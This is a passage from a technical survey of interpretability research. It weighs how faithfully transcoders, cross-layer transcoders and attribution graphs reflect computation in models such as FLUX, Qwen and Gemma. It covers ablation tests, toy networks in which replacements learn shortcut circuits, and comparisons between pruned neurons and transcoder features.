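If the two latents are equally long, a cosine of 0.784 means the squared error is 43% of the original's squared length. That is a large error, but it built up over 16 blocks and four steps. Mazur and colleagues give no similarity for two unrelated images, so it is hard to say how good 0.784 is.

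In ten pairs of images that the researchers show, the replacement keeps the composition, the placement of objects, their broad outlines and the style, but changes textures, small objects and sharp edges. The transcoders are therefore probably a better guide to how FLUX lays out a scene than to how it draws fine detail.

### Ablations in the original image model

Mazur and colleagues tested whether their graphs hold in FLUX itself, using graphs for 86 target features, 51 in the image stream and 35 in the text stream. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one feature at one position and one denoising step, not a whole image. From each graph they took the 30 features with the most influence on the others and ablated them one at a time in the original model. To ablate a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the MLP output at its own position. They then measured how much the pre-activations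 of the other 29 changed.

This gives 870 ordered pairs per graph. At most half can show an effect, because a feature acts only on later layers, and the researchers dropped pairs in which the predicted and measured effects were both practically zero. For the rest, they compared the size of the change with the influence in the graph, summed over paths of any length:

| Target features | Mean Spearman correlation (range) | Mean Pearson correlation (range) |
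|---|---|---|
| Image stream | 0.676 (0.346–0.895) | 0.769 (0.610–0.910) |
| Text stream | 0.545 (0.323–0.730) | 0.744 (0.368–0.931) |

A few very large effects can dominate the Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, more easily than the Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks. The gap between the two correlations suggests that the graphs identify the strongest effects well but rank the weaker ones poorly. Pairs with similar predicted influence could have measured effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

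Mazur and colleagues insist on ablating features in the original model because the graph comes from the local replacement model, so an ablation there would agree with the graph by definition. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the influence scores ignore signs and an ablation can switch other features on or off. Even the replacement model would therefore not match the scores perfectly. Running the same ablations in both models would have shown how much of the disagreement comes from the scores and how much from the transcoders.

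The image-stream correlation is close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found in their 18-layer language model. The FLUX result is somewhat more impressive because attention was free to respond to each ablation, while Ameisen and colleagues held it fixed. But neither correlation shows how much of the agreement comes from activation size alone. A very active feature adds a large vector to the stream, which tends to raise both its influence in the graph and its measured effects. Mazur and colleagues do not report how well activation alone predicts the effects.

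They also acknowledge that the 86 targets, which come from their case studies, are "not an independent sample". For those studies they inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention worked. This avoids selecting directly for success, but graphs that suggest a clear hypothesis may well be better than average.

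Results from two more image generators show that similar images do not guarantee a more accurate graph:

| Model | Mean latent cosine similarity | Median Spearman correlation, image targets |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.92 | 0.57 |

The graphs were least accurate for the model whose images the transcoders reproduced best. The comparison is rough because the models use different latents and the researchers chose the target features differently. The transcoders for Stable Diffusion were also much less sparse, with up to about 3,000 active features per token.

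### Edge weights over several turns

When a text is long, a graph with separate nodes for every token soon becomes too large to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs on the average activation over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens in total, this cuts the number of possible nodes from about 128,000 to about 5,000.

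The researchers placed SAEs at four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba. The weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is the average, over the tokens of the source turn, of

a(s) · (d · g)

where a(s) is the activation of s, d its decoder vector, and g the gradient of t's average pre-activation over its own turn. No transcoder stands between the layers, so the weight is a first-order estimate of an effect that passes through the model's own blocks.

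To test the weights, Der and colleagues added a vector of length 1 along the source feature's decoder direction at every token of the source turn and measured the change in the target's pre-activation. They did this for the 40 strongest edges in each graph, using 300 conversations of two, four or six turns and three types of SAE, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The effect had the same sign as the edge almost every time, and in at least 95% of cases in every graph. The sizes of the effects also correlated with the sizes of the edge weights, most weakly for the turn-averaged SAEs, but the correlations fell as conversations grew longer.

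Der and colleagues measured the response in Qwen itself, with its own MLPs, rather than in a model made of SAE reconstructions. They do not state whether attention patterns could change during the test, so it may have missed effects that depend on such changes.

They attribute the fall in correlation to higher-order effects, which a gradient does not capture. Suppose changing one token raises the target by 1, but every pair of changed tokens lowers it by 0.01 because the two compete for attention. With 10 tokens there are 45 pairs, so the true effect is 9.55, close to the linear estimate of 10. With 100 tokens there are 4,950 pairs, so the true effect is 50.5, about half the linear estimate of 100. Such errors lower a correlation when they affect some edges more than others.

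There may be a simpler reason as well. The edge weight includes the source's activation and averages over its turn, whereas the intervention adds one unit at every token, whatever the activation. Suppose that the model is perfectly linear and that each changed token raises the target by 0.01:

| Source feature | Edge weight | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation 5, turn of 10 tokens | 0.05 | 0.10 |
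| Activation 2, turn of 100 tokens | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The stronger edge has the smaller effect even though the gradient is exact. Longer conversations contain more turns of different lengths, so this mismatch could also lower the correlation, unless the researchers made an unreported correction for it.

The near-perfect agreement on signs supports the linear approximation in Qwen, but it is only weak evidence that Qwen computes with these features. A gradient should predict the effect of a small push along almost any direction, including a random one. The turn-averaged SAE's edges passed the sign test even though the SAE reconstructs individual tokens poorly. Its relative squared error is 0.097 for the average activation of a turn but 1.80 for individual tokens, which is worse than the error of 1 from a vector of zeros.

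### Entity swaps and matched controls

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) compared chosen features with random ones, using Gemma-2-2B and a public cross-layer transcoder. For each prompt, their method sorts the features of an attribution graph into labelled groups, such as "Texas" or "say Austin", by how the features respond to four or five related prompts.

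To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one entity for another, much as Lindsey and colleagues had swapped Texas for California. They set the groups for the original entity to −2 times their activation and amplified the groups for the new one, by default 20 times. They let attention change throughout, and regard this as a stronger test than one with frozen attention, which forces some direct effects to appear.

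For every swap, they also ran three random sets of features. Each set had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled set, but contained none from the labelled groups. These are the results at the default strength, in per cent:

| Questions about | Old answer disappears: labelled | Old answer disappears: random | New answer appears: labelled | New answer appears: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
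| US state capitals | 92.8 | 83.4 | 31.4 | 4.6 |
| Authors of books | 64.4 | 88.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Company founders | 64.4 | 87.4 | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Painters | 37.8 | 74.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

The labelled features removed the old capital in 93% of cases, but random features removed it in 83%, and in the other three domains random features removed the old answer more often than the labelled ones did. Removing the old answer is therefore weak evidence for the labels, since almost any large disturbance can make the model lose its answer. Producing a particular new answer is much harder, and the labelled features were far better at this than the random ones.

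A correlation shows that, among the features tested, those with more predicted influence tend to have larger effects, but it doesn't show what other features would have done or whether a feature's effect is specific to the concept in its label.

The success rates rose when Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each swap, searched for a better strength and kept the best result:

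| Questions about | Labelled | Random | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Authors of books | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Company founders | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Painters | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The last column is a second control. It ignores the labels and uses the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled set. Its failure shows that high influence alone isn't enough to redirect an answer.

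The controls had fewer chances to succeed, since the random condition used the best of three sets and the influence condition had only one. The 0.7% for random features is also hard to reconcile with the 4.6% in the previous table, because the best of three sets should do at least as well as a typical one. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap of 70 percentage points, but the gap for painters is less certain.

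Such details can greatly change the results of the influence control. An earlier version, tested on swaps from the 49 other states to Texas, let influential features inherit labels and tried different combinations of them. Sets of 21 to 200 features succeeded for 63 to 82% of the states. When Birardi and Paulo removed that advantage, the success rate fell to between 2 and 12%. The method's own groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 states, and hand-labelled groups succeeded for 38.

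The swaps also provide some evidence that the model uses intermediate steps. Changing only the features for the book changed the author in 63% of cases, more often than pushing the model directly towards the author's name did. But changing only the features for the entity named in the prompt worked in 5% of cases on average, even though the graph traces the answer back to that entity. The graphs freeze attention, so they may miss part of how the model carries that information forward.

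A control can also reduce how much of an improvement is attributed to a graph. FLUX tends to draw a "white stop sign" in red. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red, either alone or with three others chosen by different rules, and had a person label the images without knowing which rule had been used. Suppressing the red feature alone gave the requested colour in 56% of images, and adding three features from the graph raised this to 82%. Adding three features that were often active alongside the red feature gave 77%, which was not statistically significantly different from the graph's result. Suppressing these features destroyed the object in 22% of images, compared with 14% for the features from the graph, so the main advantage of using the graph was that it damaged fewer objects.

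### Checks that a poor dictionary can pass

Mazur and colleagues also checked that the edges into each target add up to its pre-activation, apart from constant terms. Before pruning, the average discrepancy was 7.9% for image targets and 5.1% for text targets, mainly because the software drops very small edges. This checks whether the contributions are fully counted rather than how well the features explain the target, because error nodes make up whatever the features miss. In the pruned graphs for image targets, features supplied 46% of the total and error nodes 30%.

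A local replacement model likewise matches the original model on the prompt it was built for, whichever dictionary it uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) nevertheless treats a fall in average KL divergence over ten samples, from 46.96 without error nodes to 0.0014 with them, as evidence of a faithful approximation. The value without error nodes is more informative about the transcoders, and it is far worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary would give.

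Completeness and replacement scores also measure only the graph, and they can move in the opposite direction from a test on the original model. In the study by Der and colleagues, both scores rose as conversations grew longer, while edge weights agreed less with measured effects.

The ablations in FLUX test whether a graph transfers to the original model, because that model's response can differ from the influence the graph predicts. The entity swaps test whether the labels transfer to Gemma, but they don't use the edge weights, so a graph with the right groups could pass even if the connections between them were wrong.

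## Toy networks where the outputs match and the circuit is wrong

When two methods give different circuits for a language model, it is hard to tell which is wrong, because nobody knows the true circuit. Small networks with a known mechanism avoid this problem, and researchers have used them to show two ways a transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs by different steps. It can memorise an example that the network doesn't treat as special, or replace a multi-step computation with a lookup table.

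### A feature for one repeated example

Olah studied a one-layer network that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the transcoder's training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. On this data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the network's own neurons. Olah then replaced some of the inputs with copies of a single data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). With copies making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that adds

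p · ReLU(s(p·x) − b)

to the output, where s and b are learned constants. The feature becomes active when the input resembles p, and it writes p. The original network contains nothing like it, since it handles every number separately.

The sparsity penalty explains why the feature appears. Let s = 1 and b = 2. On the input p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the feature activates at 1 and writes (1, 1, 1), the correct answer. The network's own method uses three active features for the same input. If each active feature adds λ to the penalty and copies of p make up a fraction q of the data, memorising p lowers the average penalty by 2λq. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determines whether such features form.

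The transcoder gets this saving only if its three ordinary features stay inactive on p, and training rotated their encoder vectors to keep them inactive. For example, a feature that computes x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ instead of x₁ still gives 1 on the input (1, 0, 0), but gives 0 on p. It gives 0.5 instead of 1 on (1, 1, 0), but such inputs are rare if most of the numbers are zero.

### Matching the derivatives

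The transcoder's output is correct at p but changes incorrectly when the input changes slightly. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the original's first three outputs become (1.1, 1, 1). In the example above, the memorising feature's activation rises to 1.1, so the transcoder gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). For these three inputs and outputs, the original's Jacobian is the identity matrix, while every entry of the transcoder's is one.

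Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating it directly would be very expensive for a language model, since a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has a Jacobian with almost 17 million entries. The training uses a random vector v instead:

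K · ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

K is a constant, and averaging over many choices of v gives the full penalty. We can check this on the example, using K = 1 and the eight vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1. The two vectors whose entries all have the same sign give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is 6. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, computes the products without forming the full matrices.

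With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the three numbers remained slightly rotated. But a transcoder can also learn features that change its derivatives while barely changing its output. At x = 1, the feature ReLU(x − 0.999) adds only 0.001 to the output but adds 1 to the slope. A penalty on total activation does little to discourage such a feature, whereas a penalty on the number of active features counts it in full. The tanh penalty that Olah used is closer to the second kind.

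A perfect match between the Jacobians may not be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects its Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. A transcoder doesn't have to reproduce the nine small ones. It is unclear how to decide when the match is good enough, and Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

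Olah also argues that divergence should be limited, because each transcoder has to reproduce the network's true state after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) weakens this argument, because its features can write the result of a later step before that step takes place.

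### A two-step circuit and its lookup table

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

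g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The sum of e, f, g and h therefore reaches 2, and i becomes 1, only when both XORs are true.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, with eight live features in the first layer and none in the second. These are the steps for a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1:

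| Layer | Original network | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| First | Two neurons write e = 1 and h = 1 | One feature, specific to this input, writes e = 1 and h = 1 |
| Second | One neuron reads the sum of 2 and writes i = 1 | No feature is active; the first-layer feature writes i = 1 |

Four of the eight features activate on the four inputs with a true answer. The other four activate on cases where one of the XORs is false. On inputs with a false answer, two or three features are active, and their positive and negative contributions to i cancel.

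The CLT matches the network's state after every layer but misrepresents how the network computes the answer. If we erase h after the first layer of the original network, the second-layer neuron's inputs sum to 1 and i drops to 0. According to the CLT's circuit, i would stay at 1, because the first-layer feature has already set it. The replacement and completeness scores for attribution graphs would not reveal the mistake, because both would be perfect with no reconstruction error.

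Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly. Their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and were active only when the answer was true, as in the original network. A PLT's second layer has to produce i from the residual stream, so it can't use this shortcut. A PLT can still be unfaithful within a layer, as Olah's example shows.

### What an extra decoder costs

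The shortcut uses fewer active features, just as memorising p did. A two-step circuit needs at least one active feature in each layer, while the lookup table needs only one in total for an input in the table. That feature needs a second decoder vector, but a TopK activation limits only the number of active features, so the extra vector adds no penalty.

The tanh penalty described earlier for CLTs, λ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a), increases with the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors d, but an additional vector increases it very little. If a feature writes equally long vectors to nine layers, d is only three times as long as one of them, because its length is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths.

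The tanh function further reduces the extra penalty for a second decoder vector. If the expression inside the tanh is 2 for a feature with one decoder vector, the penalty is 0.96λ. Adding a second vector of the same length raises the expression to 2.83 and the penalty to 0.99λ, while a separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.96λ.

In general, a shallow network needs many more units than a deep one to do the same computation, which should discourage shortcuts. Here a small lookup table is enough because there are only 16 inputs. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in a language model. But shortcuts for common cases would still be possible, and training would favour them for the same reason it favours a feature for a repeated example.

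The ability to write across layers also makes CLT graphs shorter. In a CLT, a feature that persists through ten layers looks the same as a shortcut that skips real intermediate steps. To tell them apart, Lange and colleagues suggest blocking information from passing from one layer to the next in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the layers merely build up the same feature together, and should fail if the computation has a real intermediate step.

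### Early layers in three language models

To look for the same bias in real models, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs, which were also trained jointly across layers, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. The imbalance seems to come from the cross-layer design rather than the activations of GPT-2's first layer.

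The shift is less extreme in a larger model. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. Their method activates exactly 360 features per token and lets training decide how to divide them among the layers:

| Layer of Qwen3-8B-Base | Active features per token |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13.8 |
| 16 (the peak) | 14.4 |
| 36 | 0.9 |
| Average | 10 |

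Most features went to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. A JumpReLU CLT peaked in the same layer, so the concentration in GPT-2's first layer is not a general rule. But early layers still received more features than their low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layers received very few. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both patterns to the fact that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty, which agrees with Lange and colleagues' argument.

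An uneven allocation does not prove that the circuits are wrong, since early features may legitimately persist. Attribution graphs give somewhat more direct evidence. For Gemma-2-2B, Lange and colleagues calculated the share of positive contributions to the top prediction from features up to each layer. This share grew steadily through the network with PLTs, whereas with a CLT nearly all the positive contributions came from layers 0 and 1. The number of prompts is 60 in the text but 45 in the plot's caption, which matters little for such a large contrast. A bigger weakness is that different teams trained the two dictionaries, so the layout may not be the only cause of the difference.

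### Does Gemma recite the MIT licence or use grammar?

The two dictionaries can also lead to different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT licence, a standard text in much open software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty after "and/or".

The PLT graph has two groups of late features that produce this answer. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs in general. Lange and colleagues conclude that the model applies its ordinary grammar and adds a small memorised correction. In the CLT graph, the features for "sell" connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the general verb features, so the sentence appears to be memorised outright.

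Other tests support the verb features. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Setting them to −0.7 times their activation changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence that Lange and colleagues invented, which the model can't have memorised.

This is good evidence that Gemma can use these features, but it does not show how much they contribute to the original prediction. A model is also likely to memorise a widely copied licence. Olah points out that a feature for a single data point is faithful if the model itself treats that data point as special. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could be right in this case, and that the intermediate step could be an artefact of the PLTs.

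### Two objections from readers

One reader of the paper's forum version wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the original network disagree. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. In the toy network, such inputs would have to lie outside the 16 in the training data. For example, with a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the original gives e = 2 and therefore i = 1, even though c XOR d is false. A lookup table would not necessarily repeat this mistake.

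Lange agreed that the test would be useful but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school work differently, even though they give the same product for all whole numbers. The two positions are closer than they seem if the test also includes predictions about interventions. As the example with h shows, two circuits that agree on every input can respond differently when someone erases an intermediate value. This matters to someone who wants to edit or monitor a model's internal steps.

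Another reader asked whether the shortcut matters, since a single layer could solve the toy task. Lange replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original network solved the task, and that network used two steps. This reply is convincing for the toy network, because its steps are known.

The same reader found the licence example less persuasive, because it might show only that one CLT missed one feature. Lange answered that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions systematic. The toy network and the calculation of decoder penalties are evidence of a systematic incentive, but the licence example adds little, because it involves one prompt and nobody knows the true circuit. Lange said more case studies were under way.

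### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

In the toy networks so far, the transcoders found a sparser way to compute the same outputs. SAEs can also reconstruct activations well without finding the features behind them, even when their number of features and sparsity match the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this with artificial activations made from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active in each activation vector, and each SAE had 3,200 features with a target L0 of 20.

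When all directions were active equally often, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, which selects the largest activations across a whole batch, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. The researchers suggest that TopK leaves less room for alternative solutions because it strictly limits the number of active latents for each activation vector.

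A rough calculation suggests that reconstruction is easy in this setting. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting that component removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times would leave about a tenth of the squared length, so a good search through a random dictionary could explain more variance than the SAEs did.

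In a more realistic version, some directions were active far more often than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Real features are also correlated, which this test leaves out. Still, the results don't justify dismissing trained dictionaries altogether. Shi and colleagues cite a study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, in which SAEs with frozen random decoders gave much worse control over the choice than trained ones.

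The study did not include transcoders, but several of the same researchers later tested them on a small language model with known units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, with exactly 8 active per token. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features and 8 active per token. Either could in principle have recovered the true output vectors exactly.

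| Measure | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average cosine between a neuron's output vector and the closest feature | 0.465 | 0.709 |

The transcoder did much better, and the advantage held for other sparsity levels and activation functions. Korznikov and colleagues think that having to reproduce the MLP's response to its input rules out some convenient but wrong solutions. Yet the transcoder's average cosine was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees, even though its error was only 1%. Poor recovery of rare neurons may explain part of the low average, which gives them as much weight as common ones. The result also shows that TopK's near-perfect recovery of random directions does not carry over to a trained network.

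### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

One way to make a replacement respond more like the original is to change its units. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replaced the features of a transcoder with small linear maps:

ŷ = Σ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) · UₜVₜx

Each term has a gate, φ, which determines whether transform t is active. If it is, the matrices Uₜ and Vₜ transform the input x. A transform can write different directions for different inputs, whereas a transcoder feature can only write one fixed direction with varying strength.

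This removes a conflict between sparsity and derivatives. A transcoder with k active features can respond to changes in at most k directions of its input. In Olah's example, the true response at p involves three directions, so a single active feature cannot match it. A single transform that passes the first three numbers through unchanged would give the right output and, as long as its gate stayed constant, the right Jacobian.

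In the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, the mixtures' Jacobians matched the MLP's considerably better than transcoders' did at the same L0. The transcoders' match seemed to worsen as they grew, while the mixtures' match was more stable. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had lower reconstruction error at equal sparsity than transcoders that took 1,024 times as much compute to train. Comparing at equal L0 favours the mixtures, though, because one active transform can do far more than one active feature. Its matrices can have a rank of up to 512, and researchers still have to interpret them.

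Lindsey and colleagues found transforms that were active under understandable conditions, such as on Spanish text, but what the transforms did was harder to interpret. Many edges in their graphs ran through transforms that respond to words such as "is" or "Assistant". The method also needs a separate SAE to supply the features that the transforms connect. Shi and colleagues still describe the method as preliminary in their 2026 survey.

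Oldfield and colleagues independently developed a similar design in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025). The transforms in this design have full rank but share parameters to keep the total manageable. The design outperformed transcoders on the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy, which is evidence of better reconstruction but not necessarily of the same mechanism. Jacobians allow a more direct comparison of mechanisms, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses them to compare Gemma 3 transcoders with the model's own neurons.

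### Changing how cross-layer transcoders train

Better units within a layer would not stop a CLT from skipping layers. Lange and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, instead of concatenating the vectors and taking the length of the result. Writing to nine layers would then count nine times as much as writing to one, rather than three times as much.

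A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The tanh may be why. In the earlier example, adding the lengths raises the input to the tanh from 2.83 to 4, but raises the penalty only from 0.99λ to just under λ, so the second decoder vector still adds little to the penalty. A penalty that keeps rising with decoder length might work better, but it would also reduce the activations of useful features.

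Another proposal is to discourage large differences in activity between layers. Experiments by Zhuo and colleagues suggest that this would reduce performance only slightly. A CLT that had to use exactly 10 features in every layer left 27.6% of the variance unexplained and had a replacement score of 0.58, compared with 27.1% and 0.62 when training could choose the allocation. The experiments did not test whether equal activity made the circuits more faithful. A CLT could meet the requirement with features that correspond to no real step in the network's computation, a risk that Lange and colleagues also recognise.

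They also suggest letting features write only to nearby layers, for example the next five. In an 80-layer model, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would require much less compute. A cross-layer transcoder could no longer take long shortcuts, but it could still skip a step within each window, as it did in a network with only two layers.

Jacobian matching would address the shortcut in that network more directly. On the input traced earlier, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount in the original network. In the CLT, i doesn't change, because no second-layer feature is active. Penalising this difference would push the CLT to learn the second step, provided the penalty compares each layer's response to its own input. Comparing only how the final output depends on a, b, c and d could miss the problem, because a lookup table can match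 those slopes without the intermediate step.

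## Gemma 3 features that improve reconstruction but not predictions

Researchers train transcoders because individual neurons are hard to interpret, but many transcoder features are near copies of individual neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski tested public transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 and other open models against the models' own neurons, keeping only the few dozen most active neurons on each token. After a learned correction, the neurons reproduced the models' original predictions better than the transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

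### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

The MLPs in Gemma 3 are gated, which means that each neuron computes two dot products with the input x and combines them:

a = σ(g) · u, where g = p·x and u = q·x

Here p and q are the neuron's two input vectors, and σ is a smooth version of the ReLU function. The MLP then adds the neuron's output vector, multiplied by the activation a. With g = 3, the activation is about 9 when u = 3 and about −9 when u = −3, so changing the sign of u reverses the direction of the neuron's contribution.

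Different inputs produce these two cases. For large activations, the gradient of a with respect to x is about u·p + g·q, which is 3(q + p) in the first case and 3(q − p) in the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features, with encoder vectors q + p and q − p and opposite decoder vectors, so the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 features. They keep the k largest activations on each token, with k between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero.

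The pruned MLP has the form of a transcoder, but it is much narrower than Gemma's public ones, which have up to 262,144 features per layer. In Gemma 3 4B it was a poor replacement at first, with an FVU above 1, which is worse than always guessing the mean. The likely cause is an extra normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski added a correction:

ŷ = My + b

where y is the pruned MLP's output and M is a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix that starts as the identity. They trained M and b on about 164 million tokens of web text to lower FVU and KL divergence together. M is the same for every token, so it changes what each neuron writes but not when the neuron is active.

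With this correction, the neurons' KL fell below the transcoders', but their FVU stayed substantially higher. The neurons also had lower KL than the transcoders in the other models. Adding either a linear path from the MLP's input or another trained vector for each neuron lowered FVU but not KL.

### What a low reconstruction error leaves open

FVU gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose that an MLP's output has a variance of 9 in a direction that later layers do not use and a variance of 1 in a direction that determines the next word. A replacement that copies only the first direction has an FVU of 0.1 but loses the information needed to predict the word, while one that copies only the second has an FVU of 0.9 and still gets the word right. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

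The two measures also diverge among the transcoders for Gemma 3 4B:

| Transcoder | Active features (layer 22) | FVU (layer 22) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64 | 0.166 | 0.77 |
| Standard | 32 | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| Encoders started at neuron directions | 32 | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| Google's, sparser version | 47 | 0.156 | 4.59 |
| Google's, denser version | 154 | 0.106 | 1.23 |

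The KL values are so large that they probably come from replacing the MLP in every layer. The FVU of Google's transcoders is for a different version of the MLP output, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. But with 32 active features, starting the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones raised FVU slightly and lowered KL.

A moderate FVU is also weak evidence that a replacement has the same parts as the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary gated MLPs to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with as many neurons as the original left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and recovered 72.6% of the original neurons. A copy with an eighth as many neurons left 15.2% unexplained and recovered only 0.9%.

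The comparison between neurons and transcoders is uneven, however, because the correction for neurons was trained directly on KL. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the public Gemma 3 transcoders on squared error and fine-tuned only "a select few" of their dictionaries on KL as well. A matrix like M might also help the transcoders, as a small trainable layer helped the SAEs that Karvonen tested, but Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the correction only for neurons. The corrections in different layers may also have learned to compensate for one another, as transcoders did in the four-layer model, though the FVU term should limit this.

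The results show that replacements can rank differently by FVU than by KL. They also suggest that the most active neurons hold most of the information needed for the predictions, since a fixed matrix could hardly restore what pruning had removed. It is an open question whether neurons would still beat transcoders with the same correction.

### Features that match a single neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature when both its encoder and decoder closely match those of the same neuron. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. This is far above chance, since the closest of 20,480 random directions in 2,560 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08.

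Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. These are the figures two-thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models, with a threshold of 0.6 and the sparser transcoders:

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
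| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The share of the dictionary rises partly because larger models have more neurons while the transcoders stay the same size. The share of activations depends on the threshold and the layers. With a threshold of 0.7, it averaged 43 to 55% over the second half of these models' layers and 12 to 27% over the first half. In Qwen 3 1.7B, it was only 14% in the second half.

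Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder tested except one, where the figure was about 38%. This overlap may help explain why Arora and colleagues could find small circuits made of neurons.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature is typically active about a third as often as its neuron, so it is not an exact copy. This selectivity may make it easier to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two features and asked which feature a new excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from their strongest activations, but clearly worse with neurons when the excerpts covered the whole range of activations.

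### The Jacobian test

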